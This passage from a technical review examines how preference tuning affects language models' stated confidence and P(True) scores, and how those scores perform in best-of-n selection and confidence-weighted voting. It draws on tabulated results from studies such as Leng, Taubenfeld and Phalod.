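adjusted reward = r + w × (r − m) × (s − 0.5)

In this formula, r is the reward for the answer without its confidence, m is a running average of recent rewards, s is the stated confidence rescaled from 0 to 1, and w is a constant, which Leng and colleagues set to 2. If an answer's reward is one point above the average, a stated confidence of 10 adds 1 to the reward, 8 adds 0.6 and 2 subtracts 0.6. If the answer's reward is one point below the average, the signs reverse.

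PPO-C has two features that may limit its value for best-of-n. First, the adjustment is linear in s, so the model maximizes its expected reward by writing 10 whenever the answer is likely to beat the average and 0 otherwise. Under a proper scoring rule, it would do best by giving an honest probability. Second, the average m covers many prompts, so if some prompts tend to receive high rewards, the model is rewarded for confidence in all their answers, including the worst one. PPO-C may therefore train the model to recognize the kind of question instead of the better answer. PPO-M compares answers to the same prompt, so its training signal suits best-of-n better.

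The next table shows how the two repairs changed the results of ordinary PPO for Llama3-8B with step-by-step reasoning. Each cell gives the change in AUROC (higher is better), followed by the change in ECE (lower is better).

| Question set | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +0.027 / −0.066 | +0.035 / −0.102 |
| SciQ | −0.013 / −0.047 | −0.029 / −0.068 |
| CommonsenseQA | −0.050 / −0.021 | −0.024 / −0.060 |
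| TruthfulQA | −0.018 / −0.044 | −0.066 / −0.144 |
| Object Counting | +0.032 / −0.079 | +0.023 / −0.113 |
| Professional Knowledge | −0.018 / +0.002 | +0.037 / −0.051 |

Leng and colleagues write that both methods consistently give lower ECE and higher AUROC. Their results support the claim about ECE, which was lower than with ordinary PPO in 23 of the 24 combinations for PPO-M and in all 24 for PPO-C. But AUROC was higher in only 13 combinations for PPO-M, two of them by 0.0001, and in 16 for PPO-C. AUROC improved more often for Mistral-7B with step-by-step reasoning, where PPO-C raised it on all six sets and PPO-M on five. Both methods also do better when compared with PPO with confidence requests, which is the fairer baseline if a developer wants the model to practice stating its confidence.

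After PPO-M, Mistral-7B's direct answers to SciQ had an ECE of 0.011, close to perfect, but an AUROC of 0.509, close to chance. The model was right 88.8% of the time, so it would get similar figures by writing 9 for almost every answer. Leng and colleagues' analysis of TruthfulQA suggests that something similar happened to Llama3-8B. At the position where the model writes its confidence, 10 was especially probable after ordinary PPO, and 9 was after PPO-M. Replacing 10s with 9s improves calibration when about 90% of answers are right, but it gives best-of-n no new information for choosing among answers.

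Strengthening PPO-C's correction by raising w from 0.5 to 2 improved the calibration of Llama3-8B's direct answers to CommonsenseQA, lowering ECE from 0.155 to 0.046. But the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, fell from 8.03 to 7.87, and the AUROC on TruthfulQA fell from 0.555 to 0.486, which is below chance. Using PPO-M and PPO-C together didn't improve on using either alone.

### A repair that improved the ranking

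The PPO-M loss also works with DPO, in a version called CDPO that adds the two confidence terms to the usual DPO loss. CDPO trains the answering model directly on examples of high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. In PPO-M, the model learns this pattern only through the reward for the responses it writes.

CDPO raised the AUROC over ordinary DPO in all 24 combinations, sometimes by a lot. The figures below are for answers with step-by-step reasoning.

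| Model and question set | AUROC, DPO → CDPO | ECE, DPO → CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 0.525 → 0.718 | 0.418 → 0.189 |
| Mistral-7B, SciQ | 0.584 → 0.762 | 0.094 → 0.055 |
| Llama3-8B, GSM8K | 0.545 → 0.605 | 0.416 → 0.331 |
| Llama3-8B, SciQ | 0.638 → 0.704 | 0.113 → 0.039 |

Part of this gain may come from training on more data. When Leng and colleagues trained the Mistral model further with ordinary DPO on the same pairs, without the confidence terms, its AUROC on GSM8K rose from 0.525 to 0.595. The rest seems to come from the confidence terms. CDPO also spread the confidence scores over more of the scale, while PPO-M shifted them down only slightly.

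Accuracy sometimes fell. For Llama3-8B, CDPO lowered it from 57.7% to 52.8% on GSM8K and from 64.8% to 56.7% on Object Counting. Ranking candidates better doesn't necessarily improve best-of-n if the candidates themselves are worse, and none of these experiments sampled several candidates and chose among them.

### Crowding in more recent models

The models that Leng and colleagues trained are now old, but newer ones show similar or worse crowding. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested the pretrained versions of their six chat models, again asking about all four options for each MMLU question. A model that gave 100% to every option would have an ECE of 0.75. Each cell shows the ECE before and after tuning.

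| Model | Stated percentage | P(True) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.348 → 0.513 | 0.191 → 0.233 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.173 → 0.414 | 0.027 → 0.113 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.454 → 0.654 | 0.164 → 0.214 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.404 → 0.676 | 0.133 → 0.194 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.456 → 0.713 | 0.021 → 0.655 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.521 → 0.677 | 0.043 → 0.318 |

ECE rose for both scores in every model, and stated confidence was the worse calibrated of the two in every tuned model. The tuned Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of 0.713. Since only a quarter of the options it scored were right, this implies that it gave an average confidence of about 96%, if it was overconfident at every level. The comparison covers everything developers did after pretraining, so it can't isolate the effect of preference tuning. It also doesn't measure how well either score ranks answers.

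Confidence scores crowd together partly because models state higher confidence in an answer when it appears as their own message instead of the user's. The increase averaged 18 points for stated percentages and 27 points for confidence expressed in phrases. For stated percentages, it was under 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 for Qwen3 30B. Near the top of the scale, such an increase can turn different scores into ties, and presenting each candidate as the user's text might separate them again. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose this for calibration, but nobody seems to have tried it for choosing among candidates.

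*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) similarly found, in three matched pairs of pretrained and tuned models, that tuning consistently raised the confidence implied by answer probabilities but changed accuracy little. Tuning also made the models' explanations for their answers more alike, which could make candidate answers harder for a program to tell apart.

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) asked the tuned Gemma 3 4B to answer 1,000 TriviaQA questions and state a confidence percentage each time. The model put 97.7% of its answers at the ceiling, and 57.2% were right. The pooled AUROC was 0.554. Cacioli reports that tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters typically have more than 90% of their scores at the ceiling. In earlier tests of seven frontier models, Cacioli's screening method classified the stated confidence of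 all seven as invalid.

The ceiling probably includes more than one value, such as 95 and 100. If the 97.7% of answers at the ceiling all had the same score, the AUROC could reach only 0.527, even if every answer below the ceiling were wrong. Some ranking information therefore seems to remain near the top of the scale, but not much. If each of eight candidates had a 97.7% chance of scoring at the ceiling, all eight would do so on at least 83% of questions, and best-of-8 would choose mostly at random or by tiny differences in score.

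The model's internal state contained more information than its written score. The spread of its probabilities over the first token of the answer had an AUROC of 0.701, and a simple classifier reading its internal activations reached 0.805. Like the results from Orgad and colleagues' classifiers, these figures suggest that the model lost much of this information when converting it into a number. They also suggest that a score computed from probabilities might rank candidates better, although these figures are pooled too.

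The accuracy lost to crowding can be no greater than what a better score would have gained. Cacioli also sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 other TriviaQA questions. The model got all ten right on 48.2% of them and all ten wrong on 36.5%, so the choice of answer mattered on only the remaining 15.4%. Choosing a correct answer whenever there was one would have given about 64% accuracy, against roughly 57% for a single answer. For this small model on short factual questions, a useless confidence score therefore lost at most about six percentage points. The loss could be larger on questions where the model's answers vary more.

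## Nine tuned models weighting votes by their own confidence

Leng and colleagues did not use scores to choose among candidates in any of their experiments, though crowded scores like those they measured look like a poor basis for doing so. Taubenfeld and colleagues did choose among candidates this way, with nine tuned models and several kinds of score. Their method, confidence-informed self-consistency (CISC), combines a model's scores for its own answers with a majority vote, and a single setting controls the balance between the two.

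### The algorithm

CISC has four steps:

1. Sample m answers to the question, each with its written reasoning.
2. After each answer, add a short line in which the model rates its confidence. This gives candidate i a score cᵢ.
3. Turn the scores into weights with a softmax, wᵢ = exp(cᵢ/T) ÷ Σ exp(cⱼ/T), where the sum runs over all m candidates.
4. Add up the weights of the candidates that reached the same final answer, and return the answer with the largest total.

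The temperature T sets the balance between counting votes and using confidence scores. If T is very large, every candidate has nearly the same weight, and the result is a majority vote. If T is close to zero, the highest-scored candidate gets almost all the weight, and the result is best-of-n except when candidates tie for the top score. Ordinary best-of-n then picks one of them at random, whereas CISC returns the most common answer among them, so ties do less harm.

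CISC's weights are the probabilities that soft best-of-n uses to draw one candidate at random, with λ = 1/T. CISC instead returns the answer that such a draw would produce most often.

Suppose the model gives each of the four York answers to the City of Culture question a P(True) of 0.90, each of the three Glasgow answers 0.95 and the Liverpool answer 0.97. The table shows each city's share of the weight.

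| T | York | Glasgow | Liverpool | Answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% | York |
| 1 | 49% | 38% | 13% | York |
| 0.05 | 25% | 50% | 25% | Glasgow |
| 0.01 | 0% | 29% | 71% | Liverpool |

Counting votes alone gives York and the top score alone gives Liverpool, but a temperature in between gives Glasgow, which is correct. At temperature T, a lead of d in score multiplies a candidate's weight by exp(d/T). At T = 0.05, a lead of 0.035 doubles the weight. At T = 1, doubling it takes a lead of 0.69, which is impossible if all the scores are above 0.9.

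A well-chosen temperature can also undo some of the damage from tuning. If training inflated and squeezed the scores evenly, replacing every score c with A + B × c, the constant A would cancel out of the softmax, and multiplying T by B would restore the original weights exactly. A could differ between questions, but B would have to be about the same for all of them because CISC uses one temperature throughout. If rounding turned the squeezed scores into ties, no temperature could recover the lost information.

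### Nine models and four ways to score

The models were instruction-tuned, open-weight versions of Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (3, 14 and 72 billion) and Mistral (8, 22 and 123 billion). Taubenfeld and colleagues gave them 1,320 GSM8K problems, 5,000 questions from MATH, 5,000 from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and 5,761 from BigBench-Hard. Each model wrote 30 answers to every question, about 500,000 per model. To estimate accuracy with ten answers per question, for example, the researchers drew 500 random sets of ten from the 30 and averaged the results.

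The comparison covered four scores. For the first, the model wrote a 0 or a 1 for its confidence, and for the second, a number from 0 to 100. The third, P(True), used the same prompt as the first but took the probability of the 1 instead of the written digit. The fourth, response probability, is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so the model isn't asked for its confidence.

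Taubenfeld and colleagues chose a temperature for each combination of model and score by trying values from 0.0001 to 10,000 on a tenth of the data, pooled over the four question sets. The best temperatures varied between models and differed in magnitude between scores, as expected with scales as different as 0 to 1 and 0 to 100. P(True) needed low temperatures because its values were very similar to one another.

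The main outcome is the share of samples CISC saves. If a majority vote needs 18.6 answers on average to match CISC with ten, the saving is 1 − 10/18.6, or 46%. When 30 answers weren't enough to match CISC, the researchers recorded the number needed as 31, so the measured saving with ten answers can't exceed 68%.

### Results

The researchers introduced within-question discrimination (WQD) as a measure, with this formula:

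WQD = (1/N) × Σ over questions, Σ over correct–wrong pairs, [c(correct) > c(wrong)]

The bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if not, and N is the total number of pairs. A question with 15 right and 15 wrong answers contributes 225 pairs, while one with 1 right and 29 wrong contributes 29, so questions with evenly split answers carry the most weight in the average.

The table gives averages over all models and question sets. ECE and the Brier score are computed after temperature scaling. The last two columns compare CISC with a majority vote at a budget of ten. The accuracy gain is relative, so a 1.1% gain on 70% accuracy is about 0.8 percentage points.

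| Score | Within-question discrimination | ECE | Brier | Samples saved | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written 0 or 1 | 52.2% | 0.005 | 0.187 | 10% | 0.2% |
| Written 0 to 100 | 56.1% | 0.046 | 0.173 | 30% | 0.4% |
| Response probability | 59.0% | 0.090 | 0.192 | 31% | 0.8% |
| P(True) | 62.3% | 0.030 | 0.182 | 46% | 1.1% |

Ranking the four scores by within-question discrimination gives the same order as ranking them by savings, although with only four scores a random order would match one time in 24. The ECE and the Brier score each give a different order. The written 0 or 1 had by far the best ECE but was the least useful in the vote. This is probably because a model that writes 1 for nearly every answer has an almost constant score, which temperature scaling can calibrate just by moving it to the model's average accuracy. Calibration didn't predict which score would help,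 but it wasn't simply opposed to usefulness either, since P(True) came second on both calibration measures.

The comparison between the written digit and P(True) is unusually direct because both use the same prompt, answers and models. Using the probability behind the digit instead of the digit itself raised discrimination from 52.2% to 62.3%. So the models had information about which of their answers were right, and writing a single digit discarded most of it. This agrees with the decile results from Xie and colleagues, where scores that all rounded to 1.000 still ranked the answers.

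Even 62.3% is a weak signal. If a single attempt is right half the time, picking the higher-scored of two answers would be right about 56% of the time with P(True), 53% with a written score from 0 to 100, and 51% with a written score of 0 or 1.

### Were ties counted as failures?

The printed formula gives ties no credit, which would penalize written scores heavily, but the reported numbers suggest that the actual calculation did give credit. When the written score is 0 or 1, a correct answer beats a wrong one only if the model writes 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the wrong one. In the two-level notation used earlier, that happens with probability a(1 − b). For this probability to reach 0.522, the model would have to write 0 for more than half of its wrong answers, which is hard to believe of tuned models.

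It would also make the written digit a much better score than its results suggest. If a and b were the same for all questions, half credit for ties would then put the digit's discrimination at 0.72 or more, well above that of P(True) from the same prompt. Yet the digit saved the fewest samples. If ties already had half credit, 52.2% means that a is only 4.4 points higher than b, which fits the poor savings. Taubenfeld and colleagues also describe 50% as the chance level, which is true only if ties get half credit or the program breaks them at random.

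### Similar scores that still carry an order

Two earlier attempts to weight votes by confidence, including one in the paper that introduced self-consistency, had little success. Taubenfeld and colleagues say both groups blamed scores that were too similar. Their own results suggest that the similarity hurt the weighting but not the ranking. With P(True) values used directly as weights, CISC saved 32% of samples at a budget of ten. With a softmax at T = 1 it saved 30%, and tuning the temperature raised the saving to 46%.

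For Gemma 2 9B on MATH, discrimination rose almost steadily with the gap between two answers' P(True) values, so small gaps were informative, though less so than large ones.

Written scores from 0 to 100 need the opposite correction. With T = 1, a lead of ten points multiplies a candidate's weight by about 22,000, so only the highest-scored answers count. This did worse than a plain majority vote, by 0.3% with five answers, 1.4% with ten and 2.6% with thirty. The majority vote improves with more answers, so accuracy may not have fallen, but relying on the top stated confidence clearly wasted more and more of the extra answers. With a tuned temperature, the same scores gave a 0.4% gain with ten answers.

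### Counting beats picking the top score

The most important result for best-of-n is in an appendix, where Taubenfeld and colleagues report two other variants. One returns the single answer with the highest P(True), and the other uses P(True) only to break ties in the majority vote. The table shows the change in accuracy from a majority vote over the same number of answers.

| Use of P(True) | 5 answers | 10 answers |
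|---|---|---|
| Return the top-scored answer | −1.9% | −4.5% |
| Majority vote, P(True) breaks ties | +1.3% | +0.7% |
| Weighted vote, T = 1 | +1.3% | +0.8% |
| Weighted vote, tuned T | +1.6% | +1.1% |

Best-of-10 by P(True) was about as accurate as a majority vote over 5.4 answers, and best-of-5 was about as accurate as a majority vote over 4.5. Selecting by P(True) was probably better than a single attempt, but going from five answers to ten added little. Breaking ties accounts for most of CISC's advantage at five answers and nearly two thirds of it at ten. With T = 1, the weights are so similar that P(True) does little except settle ties and near-ties, which would explain why those two rows are almost the same.

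A majority vote can be much better or much worse than choosing the highest-scored answer, depending on how much the wrong answers vary. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time, and its scores follow bell curves with the average discrimination of 62.3%. Choosing the highest-scored of ten answers returns a correct one about 57% of the time, however the wrong answers are distributed. If every wrong answer is different, as often happens in mathematics, a correct answer only has to appear twice to win, and a majority vote over ten is right 96% of the time. If all the wrong answers are the same, the vote is right only 27% of the time. The measured results suggest that differing wrong answers were more common in these four question sets.

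A vote also limits how much good scores can help. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which four of five responses share a wrong answer and score 1 each, while the only correct response scores 2. The scores rank the responses perfectly, and best-of-5 would pick the correct one, but in a vote weighted by the scores the wrong answer wins by four to two. It would still win if the same five scores were assigned to the responses in any other order. A weighted vote's success is therefore only indirect evidence about its scores, and a vote can also reach the right answer when the scores favor wrong ones.

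Essays lack this protection because no two match, so choosing the best of n essays by self-score has to be compared with a single attempt or with a reward model. Taubenfeld and colleagues did not make either comparison directly.

### Where P(True) discriminated best

P(True)'s discrimination averaged 62.3%, ranging from 53.5% for the largest Qwen model on BigBench-Hard to 81.4% for the 22-billion-parameter Mistral model on GSM8K. That Mistral model had the highest discrimination on all four question sets. Averaged over models, discrimination was 67.7% on GSM8K, 64.2% on MATH, 59.7% on MMLU-Pro and 57.4% on BigBench-Hard.

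Bigger models were not consistently better at this. From smallest to largest, the three Gemma models averaged 60.0%, 63.6% and 61.5%, and the three Qwen models averaged 57.9%, 60.9% and 59.6%. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were better judges of their own answers, but their measure was pooled over questions, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

High discrimination didn't guarantee a large gain either. On GSM8K, CISC with P(True) improved accuracy by only 0.6% at ten answers, against 2.0% on MATH. This is probably because most of these models already solve nearly all GSM8K problems, which leaves few questions where the choice of answer matters.

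To find out what the scores depend on, two doctoral students read 90 responses to MMLU-Pro questions without knowing the scores or the correct answers. The responses came from cases in which CISC and the majority vote disagreed and one of them was right. The students marked reasoning that made them doubt the answer. They found it in 67% of the responses that the model had scored low compared with its other answers to the question, and in 33% of those it had scored high.

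Two flaws were much more common in low-scored responses. The model reached a result that wasn't among the options in 38% of low-scored responses and 13% of high-scored ones, and it left out necessary calculations in 22% and 2% respectively. Wavering between several plausible options was not more common in low-scored responses (11%, against 16% of high-scored ones). P(True) may therefore work partly by detecting visible defects in the written reasoning. If so, it should help less with short factual answers, which contain no working to inspect.

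### Separating questions and separating answers

Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer models, using scores that don't require asking the model for its confidence. They tested five reasoning models on AIME (competition mathematics) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science). Their best measure, the logit gap, is the difference in log-probability between the most likely next token and the twentieth most likely, averaged over the response. Its AUROC was 0.615 for telling right from wrong answers to the same question, and 0.740 for telling questions the model tends to get right from those it tends to get wrong. The question-level AUROC was higher than the within-question one in all 60 combinations of model, question set and measure.

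Part of this difference comes from the questions that within-question AUROC leaves out, which are the easiest to tell apart. When Zhou and colleagues also left them out of the question-level figure, it fell to 0.666, and the remaining difference was no longer clearly above zero.

They also found that pooled AUROC hides the problem because about 99% of correct–wrong pairs come from different questions. The correct response had the higher logit gap in 80.1% of those pairs, but in only 58.3% of pairs from the same question. The pooled AUROC was therefore 0.799, almost the same as for different questions alone.

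The logit gap separated right from wrong responses to the same question better when averaged over the end of each response than over the whole response. Over the opening tokens, it was close to chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore ranked the responses to each question by their logit gap over the last 500 tokens, with the most certain ranked highest, and gave each response a vote equal to its rank. With 256 responses per question, this raised accuracy from 78.7% to 79.7%. Four of the five models improved. The exception was GPT-OSS-20B, whose within-question AUROC was only 0.529.

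Ranks have an advantage over CISC's weights because they stay the same under any strictly increasing change to the scores. Inflating or compressing the scores therefore can't affect the vote unless it creates ties, and rank weights need no temperature. However, ranks don't reflect the size of the gap between scores. Nobody seems to have compared rank weights with a tuned softmax on P(True).

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated confidence, a classifier that reads the model's internal state, and agreement among ten sampled answers. It tested Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters on factual and mathematical questions. After calibration, the three signals had expected calibration errors of 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043, and the differences were not statistically significant.

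To see what the ECE was missing, they split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between score and accuracy in each bin, so it measures the same kind of error as ECE. Resolution is the average squared gap between each bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy. It is large when high-scoring answers are right much more often than low-scoring ones. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right. A constant score can have perfect reliability but always has zero resolution.

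This table covers the 842 test questions for which all three signals were available. The ECE figures use ten bins.

| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal classifier | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Agreement had the worst ECE, but it had the best Brier score and about twice the resolution of stated confidence. Calibrated stated confidence stayed near the average accuracy and almost never went above 0.5. The models stated their confidence by choosing among five phrases, such as "fairly confident", each with a fixed probability. When they wrote a number from 0 to 100, 13,121 of 15,000 scores were 90 or higher. The numbers had a rank correlation of only 0.13 with the phrases, so the way of asking also changed the order of the answers. Even after stating 90 or more, a model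 declined to answer 27% of the time when a wrong answer lost two points and a right one earned one.

Resolution here compares different questions, so it can't show how well a signal picks among candidate answers to the same question. In the earlier example of easy and hard questions, resolution is 0.20 out of a possible 0.25, yet best-of-8 gains nothing. But the finding favors counting how many candidates agree, which takes no further model calls because a best-of-n program already has the candidates.

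Neither study isolates the effect of preference tuning. Ghosh and colleagues planned to compare the pretrained and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, but the pretrained model used almost only two of the five confidence phrases, and the study's rules excluded such scores. Taubenfeld and colleagues tested only finished chat models and reported calibration only after temperature scaling, so their results don't show how overconfident the raw scores were. P(True) may have ranked answers better before tuning, or 62.3% may be as good as it ever was in these models.

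## Self-checks that score wrong answers above right ones

In all nine models that Taubenfeld and colleagues tested, P(True) ranked right answers above wrong ones more often than not on every question set. These averages can hide questions on which P(True) scores a model's wrong answers above its right ones. On those questions, sampling more candidates makes best-of-n less accurate, as in the biased case worked through earlier. TruthfulQA is a good place to look for such questions, because it tends to draw false answers that many people believe. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) tested P(True) on TruthfulQA and on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, with five small open-weight models.

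### How the test worked

Both question sets are multiple choice, and the models didn't write any answers. For each option, the program took the log-probability of its text given the question and divided it by the number of tokens. The option with the highest average counted as the model's answer. A softmax over the options' averages gave a baseline confidence, which Phalod calls LL-AVG. A second baseline, LL-SUM, skips the division by length, so it can favor a different option.

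The program then showed the same model the question and the chosen option and asked for "True" or "False". Models can begin either word in several ways, with or without a capital letter or a leading space, so Phalod added up the variants:

P(True) = σ(log Σ exp(ℓ over "True" variants) − log Σ exp(ℓ over "False" variants))

Here ℓ is the model's raw score (logit) for a token, and σ is the logistic function. The result is the normalized P(True), which is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False".

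Phalod measured the pooled AUROC of P(True) and LL-AVG on the same answers. To check whether a difference could be luck, the program redrew the questions at random 2,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recomputed the difference each time. The middle 95% of these differences is the bootstrap interval. The table shows the AUROC of LL-AVG, then that of P(True).

| Model | Preference-tuned | ARC-Challenge | TruthfulQA |
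|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 0.555 → 0.886 | 0.593 → 0.667 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Yes | 0.557 → 0.765 | 0.611 → 0.548 |
| Phi-2 | No | 0.547 → 0.759 | 0.590 → 0.608 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | Yes | 0.484 → 0.525 | 0.562 → 0.363 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | No | 0.511 → 0.463 | 0.614 → 0.494 |

P(True) beat the baseline for Qwen2.5-7B, with a bootstrap interval for the gain of 0.293 to 0.369 on ARC-Challenge and 0.020 to 0.129 on TruthfulQA. On TruthfulQA, it was clearly worse than the baseline for TinyLlama (−0.273 to −0.128) and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B (−0.183 to −0.060).

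An AUROC of 0.363 means that a wrong answer outscored a right one about 64% of the time. If the AUROC were the same among answers to a single question, and each answer had a 50% chance of being right, best-of-2 would be right only 43% of the time. Reversing the score would raise 0.363 to 0.637 but lower TinyLlama's 0.525 on ARC-Challenge to 0.475, so a developer would have to know in advance which kind of question to expect.

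TinyLlama's P(True) scores clearly favored wrong answers only on TruthfulQA. Overconfidence doesn't explain this, because the scores were about equally inflated on ARC-Challenge. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE and accuracy imply an average P(True) of about 0.82 on ARC-Challenge, where it was right 28% of the time, and 0.86 on TruthfulQA, where it was right 27% of the time. For Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge, P(True) had a much better AUROC than LL-AVG but a worse ECE (0.239 against 0.166).

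### What the test can and can't show about tuning

The table's second column comes from the developers' own descriptions of their models. Alibaba used DPO and further reinforcement learning on the Qwen chat models, and TinyLlama's developers used DPO on the chat version. Microsoft released Phi-2 without preference tuning. DeepSeek made its distilled model by supervised training on the outputs of R1, a larger reasoning model. The distilled model therefore had no preference tuning of its own, though R1 was trained with reinforcement learning.

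Preference-tuned models had both the best and the worst results on TruthfulQA, and one of the two untuned models also did badly. The study can't isolate the effect of tuning, because the models differ in size, data and training method, and Phalod didn't test any model both before and after tuning.

The DeepSeek result probably deserves little weight. The model got 27.8% of ARC-Challenge questions right, barely better than guessing among four options. It was trained to write long reasoning before it answers, but this test scored ready-made options and then read a single token.

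The good results may also be somewhat inflated. An option can have a high average log-probability just because its later words are predictable, so LL-AVG may pick answers that the model would never have written. Models also find it harder to reject their own wrong answers than wrong answers from other sources, and Qwen2.5 models separated right from wrong much less well when Taubenfeld and colleagues had them score several of their own answers to the same question.

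LL-SUM scored above P(True) on TruthfulQA without a second prompt, reaching 0.742 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.659 for Phi-2. The comparison isn't exact, because Phalod evaluated LL-SUM on the answers that LL-SUM itself picked.

*When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026) reports another below-chance P(True), this time on answers the model had written. The researchers had Qwen3-1.7B answer 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions 128 times each at a high sampling temperature, then split the answers to each question into 16 groups of eight. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.472 for predicting whether a group's majority answer was right, while agreement within the group had an AUROC of 0.705. The majority answer was right in 32.1% of the quarter of groups with the highest P(True), compared with 35.4% of all groups.

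Sakai and colleagues conclude that P(True) is anticorrelated with correctness in this setting, and suggest the model's reinforcement learning as a possible cause. But averaging P(True) over all eight answers in a group raised the AUROC to 0.614, which is above chance. If the model really preferred wrong answers, averaging should have made that preference clearer, so much of the below-chance result may come from noise or from how they measured the score.

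### Prompt wording

Phalod also tried a second prompt, which changed only the opening sentence to present the task as auditing an answer. On ARC-Challenge, this shifted the AUROC of P(True) by at most 0.026 for any model. On TruthfulQA, it raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620, which took P(True) from clearly worse than LL-AVG to about equal. TinyLlama stayed well below chance with both prompts (0.363 and 0.372), so the original wording can't fully explain why it scored below chance.

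Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, changed the language of the checking instruction while keeping each answer fixed. Across ten instruction-tuned models and six languages, average AUROC differed by at most 0.02 between instruction languages, and average ECE by at most 0.04. Individual scores could change much more, with one correct French answer getting a P(True) of 1.00 when the instruction was in English or French but less than 0.001 when it was in Chinese or Hindi.

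Such a shift matters to best-of-n only if it affects some candidates for a question and not others. An average over thousands of answers would barely show this, and neither study measured how often it happens.

### Why misconceptions are the dangerous case

A common false answer to the TruthfulQA question "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" is that you will get arthritis. As with York in the City of Culture question, a model that has learned this claim will tend both to give it as an answer and to rate it as correct. By contrast, a model that makes an arithmetic slip, such as writing 17 × 24 = 398 in one sample out of eight, may still be good enough at arithmetic to rate that line as doubtful when checking it.

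In the extreme case, the model always scores the misconception above the truth. Best-of-n then returns the right answer only if all n candidates are right, which has probability p^n if each attempt is right with probability p. With p = 0.3, accuracy falls from 30% for one attempt to 9% for two and under 1% for four. The accuracy of a majority vote would also fall with more attempts, but more slowly.

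Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much harder it is for a model to catch errors that it repeats. They called an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer was wrong and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. They tested four models on SciQ and TriviaQA, and in all eight combinations of model and dataset, P(True) was worse at separating right answers from self-consistent errors than from other errors, by 0.09 to 0.15 in AUROC. The lowest AUROC for self-consistent errors was 0.529, for Qwen2.5-14B on SciQ, compared with 0.674 for other errors, so P(True) never fell below chance.

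Tan and colleagues suggest widespread misconceptions in the training data as one possible cause, but they didn't test this. They also found that larger models make far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many, or slightly more, self-consistent ones.

Self-consistent errors in this strict sense can't hurt best-of-n much, because the candidates hardly ever include a right answer. They do matter for deciding when to trust an answer. Selection does harm mainly on questions where the model usually repeats the misconception but sometimes answers correctly. If larger models make fewer inconsistent errors, there may also be fewer questions on which any scorer could help.

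### Choosing among answers to such questions

All of Phalod's AUROC values are pooled, with one answer per question, so they are only indirect evidence about best-of-n.

Some direct evidence comes from older models. In *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023) sampled four answers to each of the 817 TruthfulQA questions and removed duplicates. They asked the model whether each answer was "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe" and returned the one with the highest probability of "Yes". This is best-of-4 selection with a score closely related to P(True). The table gives the percentage of chosen answers that a separate model, trained on human labels, judged truthful.

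| Way of choosing | PaLM-2 Large | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | 52.8 | 67.2 |
| Probability of "Yes", one answer at a time | 59.1 | 67.8 |
| Probability of the answer's letter, all answers shown together | 58.3 | 72.2 |

An untruthful answer had the highest self-score on about 41% of questions for PaLM-2 Large and 32% for GPT-3, though this includes questions where all the candidates were untruthful. The last row shows that GPT-3 chose a truthful answer 4.4 points more often when it saw the candidates together, so scoring them one at a time passed over a truthful candidate on at least 4.4% of questions. Across questions, GPT-3's "Yes" probability separated truthful from untruthful answers slightly worse than chance (AUROC 0.485), yet choosing by it was no worse than choosing by likelihood. Ren and colleagues don't report the accuracy of a random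 pick, so the gain over a single attempt is unknown.

*SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024) also tested models on TruthfulQA, GSM8K, TriviaQA and a conversation test, and concluded that they struggle to discriminate between their own responses. When a model failed to make a valid choice, it received the score of its worst candidate. This rule slightly favours the paper's conclusion, although such failures were often under 5%.

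The clearest sign of harm comes from stated confidence. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) had five instruction-tuned models answer each yes-or-no question 25 times and state a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. One method picked the answer with the highest confidence. The questions included 35 expert-level problems from Humanity's Last Exam and 100 ordinary factual questions from BoolQ. Each cell shows the percentage right for a single attempt, then for the most confident of 25.

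| Model | Humanity's Last Exam | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.3 → 25.8 | 61.1 → 62.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.1 → 12.0 | 74.0 → 74.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11.7 → 2.8 | 80.1 → 79.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.2 → 22.9 | 74.8 → 74.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.4 → 14.6 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

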